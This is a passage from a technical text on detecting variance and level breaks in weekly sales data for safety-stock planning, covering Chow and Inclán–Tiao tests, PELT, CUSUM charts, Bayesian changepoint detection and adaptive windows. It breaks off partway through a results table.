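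In one simulation of 1,000 observations, the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changed after the 250th. With a 90% target, the usual method covered 95.5% of outcomes with intervals that averaged 4.13 units wide. Recalculating the errors gave 90.5% coverage with an average width of 2.89. The variance of the random errors stayed the same in this test. Recalculation would help much less after a variance break, because the old random errors would actually be smaller or larger than the recent ones.

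### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models, such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, are neural networks trained on large collections of time series. They can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Many give quantiles as well as a central forecast. Demand should exceed the 0.9 quantile one time in ten, so a planner could use that quantile directly as a stock level. But many models supply quantiles only from 0.1 to 0.9, so a 98% target requires a guess about the upper tail.

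Some of these models adjust to the scale of a series. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) explains that Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the history it receives, divides by the standard deviation and reverses both steps after forecasting. If every past value doubles, the forecast doubles too. A break inside that history is harder to handle because the mean and standard deviation then mix data from before and after it. The rescaled data still show that recent weeks were more variable, but the network must have learned to use that information.

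Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied how well networks can learn to adapt when a relationship changes abruptly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind many pretrained models, on sequences containing such changes. At the change, the error rose to almost ten times its baseline, and the networks needed several more observations to recover. That was close to the best possible performance without knowing the date of the change. In a separate test using a pretrained model and disease data from Thailand, supplying the dates of policy changes reduced forecast errors by about 25% just before the changes. Both tests measured the accuracy of central forecasts, not quantiles.

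Studies of quantiles mostly report averages over many series and dates, and these averages can look very good. For the pretrained model *t₀* (2026), the share of outcomes below each quantile was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds that such averages hide substantial errors that depend on the predicted value. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) finds that Chronos-Bolt's median forecast of retail sales was too high 57% of the time. The model's middle quantiles were furthest off for products with a high coefficient of variation, but its high quantiles were more accurate.

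Accuracy also varies over time. Cho and Matteson checked the 80% intervals of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on the daily bicycle rentals, and over some runs of 100 forecasts the intervals contained fewer than 60% of the outcomes. The models had not widened their intervals enough for the summer, even though the larger errors return every year. On one dataset, coverage varied more over time with adaptive conformal prediction than with the models' own intervals, and varied less with a GARCH correction.

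The closest evidence on breaks comes from economic data. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that pretrained models' intervals stayed far too wide after the pandemic shock. In a stock system, such intervals would lead to surplus safety stock after conditions had calmed. The result does not show how quickly the models would widen their intervals after a lasting rise in variability, which is the more expensive case for a planner.

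None of these studies follows a model's high quantiles week by week after a variance break with a known date. *SynForecast* (2026) has a design that would suit such a test. It simulates pairs of series that are identical until one has a level shift, then compares their forecasts. The published experiment covers three methods that are not pretrained and measures only their central forecasts. Running a pretrained model on pairs with a variance break instead of a level shift, and scoring its upper quantiles, would show how many weeks it needs to adjust and whether it does so sooner than a smoothed variance.

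## Finding breaks in a stored history

A smoothed variance adapts to a break even if its date is unknown. A planner who can find the date can instead split the history there and make separate estimates for each part. Several statistical tests search a complete sales record for such dates. Some look for changes in the mean and others for changes in the variance, but a change in one can trigger a test for the other.

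### Changes in the mean

The Chow test, which Huang and colleagues ran on grocery sales, is designed for a single date that the planner chooses in advance, such as the week a competitor opened. The planner fits the model to the whole history and then to each part. Write S for the sum of squared residuals over the whole history, S1 and S2 for the sums in the two parts, k for the number of coefficients and n for the number of weeks. The statistic is

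F = ((S − S1 − S2) / k) / ((S1 + S2) / (n − 2k))

If the model is only a mean and the history is long, an F value above 3.84 indicates a break at the 5% level. Suppose an item's weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20, with 156 weeks before the tested date and 52 after it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.2 units. If the averages differ by 8 units, F is about 6.2. For the level-shift item, whose averages differ by 60, F is about 350.

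The threshold of 3.84 is too low for a planner who looks at a chart and tests the week where sales seem to jump. If the planner chose the date with the largest F in the middle 70% of a four-year history, the test would find a break in about a third of histories that have none. In 1993 Donald Andrews published critical values for the largest F over a range of dates. For a single mean and the middle 70% of the history, the 5% value is about 8.7, so a difference of 8 units no longer counts as a break.

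A history may also contain several breaks. In *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural-Change Models*, Bai and Perron find the dates that minimise the total sum of squared residuals for a given number of breaks. There are about 1.5 million ways to place three breaks in 208 weeks, but fewer than 22,000 possible segments. The algorithm calculates the residuals of each segment once, then builds the best division of a long stretch from the best divisions of shorter ones. Adding a break always reduces the sum of squared residuals, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. A common rule is to test each segment for a further break and stop when no test is significant.

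This shortcut requires the segments to be independent. Abdikhadir and Chong modified it for retail sales because their trend lines must meet at each break. Their version does not always find the best dates, but it came close in simulations.

All these methods compare averages, so they can miss a break that changes only the variance. If demand averages 100 units both before and after the break, two separate means fit the history hardly better than one, however much the variability has changed.

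A variance break can also make the Chow test detect a level shift that didn't happen, because the test assumes equal variance on both sides. For the item whose standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40 after week 156, the recent average is less precise than the formula implies. The false alarm rate for a test at that date is about 15% instead of the intended 5%. If the standard deviation halves instead, the rate is below 1%.

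Versions of the test that allow for unequal variances can still find too many false breaks in short histories. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, simulated series of 100 observations and tested for a break in a regression's coefficients at the 5% level. The adjusted test found a false break in 18.1% of series with no break at all, and in 27.8% of series where the only change was a fourfold rise in the error standard deviation. They then tried a two-step method that looks for a variance break in the residuals, rescales the data so that both parts have the same variance, and tests the coefficients again. This reduced the rates of false breaks to 8.3% and 16.5%, respectively.

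### Changes in the variance

Inclán and Tiao (1994), in *Use of Cumulative Sums of Squares for Retrospective Detection of Changes*, devised a widely used test for variance breaks. It starts from a series of independent errors with a mean of zero. Write C_k for the sum of the first k squared errors and T for the number of weeks. If the variance is constant, C_k should reach about half its final value after half the weeks. The test measures the largest departure from this steady growth:

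D_k = C_k / C_T − k / T

IT = √(T/2) × largest |D_k|

The week with the largest departure is the estimated date of the break. With many independent, normally distributed errors and no break, the probability that the largest departure exceeds u is about 2e^(−2u²), which is 5% when u is 1.36. To look for further breaks, the analyst splits the series at the estimated date and repeats the test on each part.

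For the item whose standard deviation doubles after week 156, IT is typically about 3.3. If the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30, IT is about 1.8, which still exceeds the critical value. If it rises from 20 to 24, IT is only about 0.8, so a planner with four years of data would usually miss the change. Köstlmeier (2021), whose software package *ICSS* runs the test, recommends it for series of about 200 observations or more, where its results are comparable to those of slower likelihood methods.

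To illustrate the calculation, suppose a forecaster's errors in the first 12 weeks are 10, −20, 10, 20, −10, −10, 20, −10, 10, −20, −10 and 10 units. In the next eight weeks they are 50, −40, −50, 30, 60, −50, −40 and 40. Both groups average zero, but the standard deviation rises from 14 to 46 units. The squared errors over the 20 weeks add up to 19,200.

| Week k | C_k | C_k / C_T | k / T | D_k |
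|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.20 | −0.148 |
| 8 | 1,700 | 0.089 | 0.40 | −0.311 |
| 11 | 2,300 | 0.120 | 0.55 | −0.430 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 0.125 | 0.60 | −0.475 |
| 13 | 4,900 | 0.255 | 0.65 | −0.395 |
| 16 | 9,900 | 0.516 | 0.80 | −0.284 |
| 20 | 19,200 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The largest departure is 0.475, at week 12. Multiplying it by √10 gives 1.50, which is above 1.36, so the test places a break after week 12. A search for a change in the mean finds no break in the same series, since the largest F statistic between weeks 3 and 17 is only 1.0.

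### False alarms from heavy tails

The factor √(T/2) is right only for normal errors. With heavier tails, squared errors vary more, and their cumulative sum departs further from steady growth even when the variance is constant. In a long series, heavier tails multiply IT by √(1 + excess kurtosis / 2). A test at the 5% level then gives a false alarm about 20% of the time for logistic errors and 45% of the time when the excess kurtosis is 3.

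A single bulk order can have the same effect. Suppose the last eight errors in the example are 150, 10, −20, 10, 20, −10, −10 and 20, so that the only change is one large order in week 13. IT is then 1.61, higher than for the genuine break.

Rodrigues and Rubia (2006), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Variance with Additive Outliers and Measurement Errors*, found that a few large outliers distort the test more than frequent ones do. Frequent outliers become part of the ordinary variation, but rare ones give the distribution a long tail. They recommend a correction by Kokoszka and Leipus, which estimates the variability of the squared errors from the data:

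KL = largest |C_k − (k/T) × C_T| / (s√T)

Here s² is the long-run variance of the squared errors, which is their variance plus an allowance for correlation between weeks. The critical value is still 1.36. Without that allowance, s is the standard deviation of the squared errors, and KL is 1.92 for the series with the genuine break and 0.62 for the one with the bulk order.

In simulations with 1,000 independent observations, Rodrigues and Rubia found that the corrected test's false alarm rate stayed slightly below 5% however large or frequent the outliers were. The test gave too many false alarms when volatility was highly persistent. Large outliers made real breaks harder to detect and pulled the estimated break date towards the middle of the series.

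Even the corrected critical value fails if the tails are heavy enough. In *Generalized Extreme Value Approximation to the CUMSUMQ Test for Constant Unconditional Variance*, Carrion-i-Silvestre and Sansó (2023) estimate how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, then choose a critical value to suit that rate and the sample size. They calibrated these values on samples of 26 to 1,000 observations, a range that includes most weekly sales histories. In simulated series of more than 100 observations with the lightest tails they considered, their test almost always detected a 50% rise in the standard deviation halfway through. It missed more of these breaks when the tails were heavier.

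They also applied the method to daily changes in 80 exchange rates. For about a third, the tails were so heavy that the variance might not be finite, which makes testing for a change in variance meaningless. Another third had variance breaks, about 100 in total, and the rest had a stable variance.

A simpler option is to look for a shift in the average absolute error. Altansukh and Osborn do this in their two-step method because absolute errors are less sensitive to outliers than squared ones. In the example, the average absolute error rises from 13 to 45 units, and the largest F is about 100. With the bulk order, the largest F is 1.7, below the critical value of 8.7. Standard software for finding level shifts can therefore also find variance breaks if the planner gives it absolute errors.

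### Level shifts mistaken for variance breaks

A level shift can cause a false positive in a variance test if the planner measures errors from one overall mean. The level-shift item has a variance of 400 around each level, but its squared differences from the overall mean of 115 average 625 before the shift and 2,425 after it. IT is then about 3.2, almost as high as for the item whose standard deviation doubled.

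Using errors from an adaptive forecast reduces the problem. With the exponential smoothing forecast used earlier, the large errors just after the shift add only about 0.5 to IT. That is not enough to trigger the test alone, but it makes a false alarm more likely.

Perron and Yamamoto (2019), in *Pitfalls of Two Step Testing for Changes in the Error Variance*, simulated 100 observations with a shift in the mean and a constant variance. As the shift grew, the false alarm rate of a cumulative-sum-of-squares test quickly approached 100%. They also tried removing the mean shift before testing the variance, but the results were still unreliable because the first step can miss the shift or put it in the wrong place.

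Their remedy is to test for a variance break while allowing for a mean shift at an unknown date, and to test for a mean shift while allowing for a variance break at an unknown date. In their simulations, these tests kept the rate of false alarms close to the intended level and detected more of the real breaks. *Testing jointly for structural changes in the error variance and coefficients* (Perron, Yamamoto and Zhou, 2020) gives the full method, which also works when the errors are not normally distributed.

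### Searching for both kinds of break with PELT

Another approach divides the history into segments, each with its own mean and variance, and charges a penalty for every break. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a fast way to find the best division, called PELT (pruned exact linear time). For normally distributed data, the cost of a segment of m weeks is

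m × (log(2π) + log(segment variance) + 1)

The logarithms are natural, and the segment variance is the average squared difference from the segment's own mean. Splitting the history at a change in either the mean or the variance therefore lowers the sum of the segment costs. PELT minimises this sum plus a penalty β for each break.

It works through the history one week at a time. For each week s, it finds the lowest cost F(s) of dividing all the weeks so far, by trying every earlier week t as the date of the last break:

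F(s) = lowest value of F(t) + cost of weeks t + 1 to s + β

If F(t) plus the cost of weeks t + 1 to s is at least F(s), then a last break at s is always at least as good as one at t, so the algorithm can drop t from all later steps without affecting the result. When breaks occur at a steady rate, the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series.

Binary segmentation, an older method, finds the best single break, splits the series there and repeats the search in each part. It is usually faster than PELT, but an early split can hide other breaks. Killick and colleagues compared the two methods on hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012. PELT found 17 changes in volatility, while binary segmentation found six, none of them between 2008 and 2012.

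The penalty determines how many breaks PELT reports. Killick and colleagues mostly use the Schwarz criterion, β = p log n, where p is the number of parameters each break adds and n is the number of weeks in the history. Each break adds a new mean, a new variance and a date, so p is 3 and the penalty is 9.0 for 20 weeks and 16.0 for 208. At 16.0, roughly 1% of stable four-year histories with normal errors would show a false break. The Akaike criterion sets β at 2p, or 6, and would produce a false break in roughly half of them.

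In the 20-week example, the cost without a break is 20 × log(960) = 137.3, omitting terms that are the same for every division. With a break after week 12, it is 12 × log(200) + 8 × log(2,100) = 124.8. The reduction of 12.6 exceeds the penalty of 9.0, so PELT includes the break. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that finds the best division for every penalty in a range. A planner can use it to see which breaks remain as the penalty rises.

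PELT also needs a minimum segment length. Weeks 5 and 6 in the example both have an error of −10, so a segment with only those two weeks has a variance of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so PELT would put breaks around that pair however large the penalty. The calculations here therefore require at least eight weeks in each segment.

A minimum length does not protect against outliers, as the comparison below shows. The critical values assume large samples, so they are only approximate for 20 weeks of data.

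| Method | Critical value | Lasting rise in variability | One bulk order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest F for the mean | 8.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Inclán and Tiao | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Corrected for heavy tails | 1.36 | 1.92 | 0.62 |
| Largest F for absolute errors | 8.7 | 100 | 1.7 |
| PELT, reduction in cost | 9.0 | 12.6 | 16.3 |

Under the normal cost function, the bulk order counts as overwhelming evidence that the variance has changed. PELT cannot put that week in a segment of its own, so it labels all of the last eight weeks as volatile.

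### Uncertainty about the date

Even when a test correctly detects a break, the estimated date may be wrong. A confidence set lists all the dates that are reasonably consistent with the data. One way to build it is to keep every date whose log-likelihood is close to that of the best date. For a 95% set in a large sample, the cutoff is a difference of about 7.35 in twice the log-likelihood.

In the 20-week example, the set runs from week 6 to week 14, although the standard deviation more than tripled. Using only the weeks after each date gives standard deviations from 36 to 46 units. Averaging the variances gives a standard deviation of 41, compared with 46 for the true post-break weeks and 31 for the whole series. Choosing a date that is too early lowers the estimate by including calm weeks, while a late date only shortens the sample. After a rise in variability, a planner who fears stockouts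 should therefore favour the later dates in the set.

Altansukh and Osborn tested whether averaging over a confidence set of break dates improves forecasts. They made a separate forecast from the data after each date in the set and took the mean. When the regression's intercept shifted slightly, the nominal 95% interval from a popular formula contained the true date only 65% of the time. A set built from likelihoods, as in the example, contained it 91% of the time, but averaged 32 observations in length, compared with 18 for the formula's interval.

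The table shows their results for 100 observations with any changes halfway through. The first two methods use a break only if the adjusted test finds one. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by that of a model fitted to the full history, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Change halfway through | Data after the estimated date | Average over the confidence set | Average over all windows |
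|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.124 | 1.029 | 1.039 |
| Error standard deviation rises fourfold | 1.185 | 1.021 | 1.051 |
| Small intercept shift | 1.008 | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Large intercept shift | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.720 |
| Large shift, standard deviation rises fourfold | 1.200 | 1.013 | 1.009 |
| Large shift, standard deviation halves | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.430 |

The confidence set avoided most of the harm from false or badly dated breaks and kept nearly all the benefit when the break was large. Averaging over all windows did better after a small shift, which is hard to date.

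They also examined quarterly growth in US labour productivity from 1970 to 2018. In the non-farm business series, they found no break in the regression's coefficients but a large fall in the error variance in 1983. No method that allowed for breaks forecast the last 20 quarters better than using the full history, as one would expect if the mean was stable.

Forecasts of a wide range of series also suggest that break dates help mainly when the changes are abrupt. Abdikhadir and Chong applied their model to the monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Overall, it was about as accurate as established methods that let the trend evolve, but it was more accurate on series with sudden changes.

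### Misleading features of sales data

Promotions create the rare, large values that cause false alarms, and may have done so in the grocery regressions. A change in how often promotions run can also look like a break in ordinary demand. Suppose an item sells an average of 100 units in a normal week and 143 in a promotion week, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. If the retailer moves from one promotion every 13 weeks to one every four, average weekly sales rise from 103 to 111 and the standard deviation rises from 23 to 27.

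Seasonality produces changes that recur every year. The wave heights that Killick and colleagues studied are volatile in winter and calm in summer, so many of the 17 changes that PELT found were just changes of season. PELT would divide the raw sales of sun cream in the same way. Short, mild cycles do less harm. In simulations by Abdikhadir and Chong, ignoring a four-period seasonal pattern hardly affected the estimated break dates. The pattern repeated many times within each segment, and its swings were about as large as the random variation.

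Correlation between weeks makes chance runs of high or low sales look like new levels. If the correlation is 0.35 between neighbouring weeks and declines geometrically at longer lags, a Chow test at a fixed date gives a false alarm about 17% of the time instead of 5%, and the Inclán–Tiao test about 11% of the time. Correlation also makes the date of a break harder to estimate. In lecture notes from the University of Washington that simulate 100 series with a known level shift, the estimated dates spread further from the true date as the correlation became more positive.

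Overlapping lead-time totals cause more trouble. With independent weekly errors and a four-week lead time, the Inclán–Tiao test applied to these totals would falsely detect a variance break in about half of all stable series. The planner should test weekly errors instead, even if the safety stock depends on the totals.

Stockouts can also look like a break in variance. Suppose weekly demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a shop starts stocking only 110 units a week. Its recorded sales then average 96 with a standard deviation of 15, so a test may show a fall in variance. If stockouts become rarer, the test may show a rise.

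The assumption of normal errors fails for items that seldom sell. If a product sells the same quantity each time, in a random one week in ten, its excess kurtosis is about 5, and the Inclán–Tiao test would give a false alarm about two thirds of the time in a long series. PELT instead has difficulty with long runs of zeros, because their variance is zero. For such items, the planner can test separately for changes in how often the product sells and in how much customers buy, or use PELT with a cost function designed for counts.

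A retailer that tests thousands of items will get many false alarms even from a sound test. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items have a real break and the test detects 80% of them. At the 5% significance level, it also flags 450 of the 9,000 stable items, so 36% of the 1,250 alarms are false.

Dividing the 5% level by 10,000 would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would raise the critical value of the Inclán–Tiao test from 1.36 to 2.54. The test would then usually miss a rise in the standard deviation from 20 to 30 units, which gives an IT of about 1.8. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict rule limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is no greater than its rank times the chosen share, divided by the number of tests. If the chosen share is 10% and the rule flags 800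 of the 10,000 items, the cutoff is a p-value of 0.8%. An IT of 1.8 has a p-value of about 0.3%, so the rule would still flag the item.

### A practical sequence

Before testing for breaks, the planner should mark stockout weeks as missing and model the effects of promotions, prices, holidays and the season. The model should use a single level for the whole history, so that any level shift remains in the residuals. If the residuals are regularly larger in one season, the planner can divide each one by the usual standard deviation for that time of year.

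The planner next searches the residuals for changes in the mean and the variance together. If PELT finds a variance break, the planner subtracts the mean of each segment and then uses the corrected test or a test on absolute errors to check whether the break depends on a few extreme weeks.

The minimum segment length should be long enough to give a useful variance estimate. A longer minimum prevents more false breaks, but the search cannot find a break more recent than the minimum length. With a minimum of 26 weeks, it cannot find a change that happened three months ago.

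Finally, the planner compares the date with delistings, price changes, new competitors and changes in how the business records sales. If many items at one store break in the same week, that suggests a shared cause. When only one item breaks and the date is uncertain, a match with an event is weaker evidence that the event caused the break. If notable events happen about once every ten weeks, a nine-week confidence set contains at least one of them about 60% of the time by chance. It helps to list the events that could plausibly have changed demand before looking at the test results.

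If no event explains a variance break, the planner can remove the largest error and run the test again. This lowers IT only from 1.50 to 1.47 in the 20-week series with the lasting rise, but from 1.61 to 0.18 in the series with the bulk order.

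## Detecting a break as new sales arrive

Searching a stored history can date old breaks well, but the safety stock for the next order depends on the most recent break, which is the hardest to find because few sales figures follow it. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, point out that standard tests cannot place a break in the last 5% to 15% of the sample, which is 10 to 31 weeks of a four-year history. These tests are also designed to be run once, so a planner who repeats one every week adds another chance of a false alarm each time.

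### How many weeks a test needs

Suppose a planner has 156 old forecast errors with a mean of zero and suspects that the variance rose on a particular date. An F test divides the average squared error since that date by the average squared error before it. With 30 new weeks, a ratio above 1.53 is significant at the 5% level. If the variance has doubled, the ratio exceeds 1.53 about 80% of the time. With 13 new weeks, the test detects the change 56% of the time.

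The table gives how many new weeks of sales are needed for an 80% chance of detection, assuming normal errors and a known break date. The stricter level suits a planner who tests many items or tests repeatedly.

| Change | 5% level | 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | 7 | 18 |
| Variance doubles (standard deviation from 20 to 28) | 30 | 108 |
| Standard deviation doubles (from 20 to 40) | 7 | 15 |

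If demand variance doubles, an item needs 41% more safety stock. Confirming the change at the stricter level takes two years, and demand may have changed again by then.

### Tracking signals

Most forecasting software watches for bias, not variance. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, from the business software company's help pages, describes a typical tracking signal:

tracking signal = running total of forecast errors / mean absolute deviation

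The tracking signal is the running total of forecast errors divided by their mean absolute deviation, a smoothed average of the errors' sizes, ignoring their signs. If forecasts are unbiased, positive and negative errors roughly cancel and the total stays near zero. When the signal exceeds a limit, by default 4.00, the planner receives a message to check the forecasting model. The total is reset to zero after a change of model.

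The level-shift item's average demand rose from 100 to 160 units. Before the shift, the smoothing forecast used earlier has a mean absolute deviation of about 17 units. The first two errors after the shift average 60 and 42 units, for a total of 102. If the deviation is updated with a smoothing constant of 0.1, it rises to about 24 by the second week, and the signal passes 4 that week.

The right limit depends on how fast the forecast adapts. With exponential smoothing, the running total of errors equals the forecast's total change divided by the smoothing fraction. A slow forecast uses a small fraction, so its totals are larger even when average demand hasn't changed. A stable item would exceed a limit of 4 in about 15% of weeks if the fraction is 0.1, but in just over 1% if it is 0.3.

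*CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) compared this signal with one that uses a smoothed average of the errors instead of the running total. Gardner simulated 1,000 series with a constant level, raised the level at period 21 and counted the periods until an alarm. The limits allowed one false alarm per 100 periods on average. For the running total, this required a limit of about 6.3 with a forecasting constant of 0.1 and about 4.1 with 0.3. The table shows the average delay when both signals smooth the errors with a constant of 0.1.

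| Rise in level, in standard deviations | Running total, forecast constant 0.1 | Smoothed error, forecast constant 0.1 | Running total, forecast constant 0.3 | Smoothed error, forecast constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The smoothed error is slow to reveal small shifts because the forecast adapts and the signal drops back before it reaches the limit. The running total permanently retains the effect of a shift, but it also retains the effect of outliers, so planners have to reset it more often. Gardner recommends the running total for expensive or fast-moving items and the smoothed error for the rest, where small changes may not justify a review.

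It is not settled whether the smoothed error or the running total is the better tracking signal. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that the smoothed error does substantially better under new performance criteria, and that published limits can give false alarm rates quite different from the stated ones.

Neither signal is very useful for detecting a variance break. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the running total typically doubles too, but so does the mean absolute deviation, so their ratio stays about the same. Some extra alarms may occur while the mean absolute deviation is still rising. After that, the signal looks normal even though the item needs twice the safety stock.

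### CUSUM charts for the level and the variance

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can watch for either kind of break. To detect a rise in the level, the planner divides each week's difference from a fixed baseline by the old standard deviation, which gives a standardised error z, and calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. A mirror-image sum detects falls. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 periods between false alarms. For the level-shift item, z averages 3 after the shift, so the sum grows by about 2.5 a week and the alarm comes after two or three weeks.

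The baseline must stay fixed. If the planner instead uses errors from the smoothing forecast, those errors shrink as the forecast adjusts to the new level of demand, and the sum for the same shift peaks at about 5.2 on average. A smaller shift would often cause no alarm.

For the variance, the chart accumulates squared errors:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z² − k)

The best allowance depends on the change the planner wants to detect. If r is the new variance divided by the old one, the allowance is k = ln(r) / (1 − 1/r), which is 1.85 for a doubled standard deviation (r = 4). A threshold of about 9.5 then gives one false alarm every 465 weeks on average. Because z² averages 1 before the break and 4 after it, the sum normally stays near zero before the break and climbs by about 2.15 a week after it.

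One bulk order can trigger an alarm on this chart. An error of 100 units on an item with a standard deviation of 20 adds 23 to the sum. Capping z² at 9 prevents a single week from causing an alarm, although real breaks then take slightly longer to detect.

As with the Chow test, a rise in variability can trigger the chart for the level. If the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays at 100, that chart signals after about 14 weeks on average, so the planner has to look at both charts to judge what has changed.

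### False alarms across 10,000 items

At a rate of one false alarm per item in 465 weeks, a planner who watches 10,000 stable items would get about 22 false alarms a week. At the rate in Gardner's experiment, there would be 100. The table shows how much longer it takes to detect a change in variance if the total is reduced to one a week. The delays are averages in weeks for normal errors, with a separate chart designed for each change in variance.

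| False alarms a week | Mean up one standard deviation | Mean up three standard deviations | Variance doubles | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10 | 2.6 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.6 | 40 | 10 |

The stricter threshold delays detection of a large level shift by only a week. When an item's standard deviation has doubled, the delay is nearly four weeks, during which the service level is about 85% instead of 98%.

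The better threshold depends on how common breaks are. If one item in three had a detectable break each year, there would be about 64 real breaks a week, and a quarter of the alarms at the looser threshold would be false. If only one item in 30 did, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, cites advice to raise k to about 0.9 for the level chart, so that shifts too small to matter don't trigger alarms.

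These rates assume independent, normal errors, and sales data would produce more false alarms. In machine learning too, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) find that current detectors miss few changes but still raise many false alarms.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Instead of an alarm, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last break. Each week the method goes through four steps:

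1. For each run length, calculate how likely the latest error was, given only the data since that supposed break.
2. Multiply the old probability of that run length by this likelihood and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a break in any week. The result belongs to a run one week longer.
3. Multiply by H instead and add up the results over all run lengths. This is the weight for a new run that starts now.
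4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities, and update the estimates for each run.

The method forecasts by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. If a break is likely, the forecast distribution widens, partly because a new run contains little data.

The probability that a break has occurred can change quickly. As a simplified case, suppose breaks occur once every three years on average and always raise the standard deviation from 20 to 40 units. An error of 60 units is then 14.6 times as likely after a break as before one.

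| Evidence so far | Probability of a break | Safety stock for 98% service |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | 41 |
| One error of 60 units | 9% | 47 |
| Two in a row | 60% | 73 |
| Three in a row | 96% | 81 |

If the second error is only 10 units, the probability falls to 5%.

Adams and MacKay applied the full method to three years of daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They assumed a mean of zero, a variance that changes abruptly and an average of 250 trading days between breaks. The example shows that the method can follow a changing variance, but they did not compare its accuracy with that of other methods.

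The probability of a break depends heavily on the assumed error distribution. In the simplified case, one bulk order with an error of 100 units raises the probability to 97%, and it takes about 11 ordinary weeks to fall back to 50%. A distribution with heavier tails would reduce this overreaction. It can be substituted because the algorithm calculates run length separately from the error model.

### Adaptive windows

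Adaptive windows use break detection to choose which data to keep. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN drops the oldest data and checks again. Otherwise, it lets the window grow as new data arrive.

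For data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

ε = √((1/n0 + 1/n1) × ln(4n/δ) / 2)

where n0 and n1 are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the tolerated error rate. If the mean has not changed, the chance of a cut at any step is at most δ. If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, the method removes the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

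These guarantees hold for any distribution within the limits, so with a short history ADWIN needs a large difference between averages to detect a break. Suppose weekly sales lie between 0 and 250 units and δ is 5%. With 156 old weeks and 52 new ones, ADWIN cuts the window between them only if their averages differ by at least 88 units. For the level-shift item, it would typically still keep all the data a year after a shift of 60 units. A refined threshold that uses the measured variance still requires a difference of about 61 units. The method suits streams with thousands of observations better than weekly sales.

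Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare windows of data by the decisions they lead to, not by their averages. In stock control, a planner would calculate the best stock level from the last week, the last two weeks, the last four and so on. To test a long window, the planner would apply its stock level to the data in each shorter window and compare the cost with that of the shorter window's own stock level. If the extra cost exceeded a threshold in any shorter window, the long window would fail. The planner would use the longest window that passed, an approach Huang and Wang call "expansion until proven guilty".

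The thresholds shrink as the shorter window grows, because chance affects its costs less. A change in demand that barely affects the best decision does not shorten the window, even if a statistical test could detect it.

Their guarantee limits the total extra cost compared with a planner who always knew the current distribution. They divide the history into nearly stable segments, whose changes are too small to distinguish from random variation. For smooth cost functions such as squared error, the total extra cost grows in proportion to the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. For less regular costs, such as those of missed sales and leftovers, the bound also grows with the square root of the product of the number of periods and the number of segments. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so a planner cannot use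 them to calculate the extra cost for a particular item.

Huang and Wang tested the method on nurse staffing, using weekly emergency visits for vomiting in New York City from 2019 to 2023. Understaffing cost 0.7 per missing nurse and overstaffing 0.3 per surplus nurse, which implies a service level of 70%. The adaptive window had a cost 3% to 64% lower than the seven fixed windows, which ranged from one week to four years. The adaptive window did about as well as the best fixed window, 30 days, on daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia.

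The results are encouraging for a planner who doesn't know the right window in advance, but the planner would still have to choose how much to scale the method's thresholds. Huang and Wang multiplied them by 5 for the nurses, by 10 for electricity and by less than 1 in simulations. A 98% target would also be harder than 70%, because at 98% an eight-week window contains a stockout only about one time in seven.

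### Whether monitoring improves forecasts

Eklund and colleagues tested a strategy in which the forecaster uses all the data until a CUSUM test detects a break, then waits five periods to collect enough new data. Over the next 20 or 60 periods, the forecast moves gradually from a model based on the full history to one based only on data collected since the detection.

In 500 simulations of each case, monitoring began at period 100, the mean shifted at period 110 and the series ended at period 150. The table shows the root mean squared forecast error divided by that of a model that ignored breaks.

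| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
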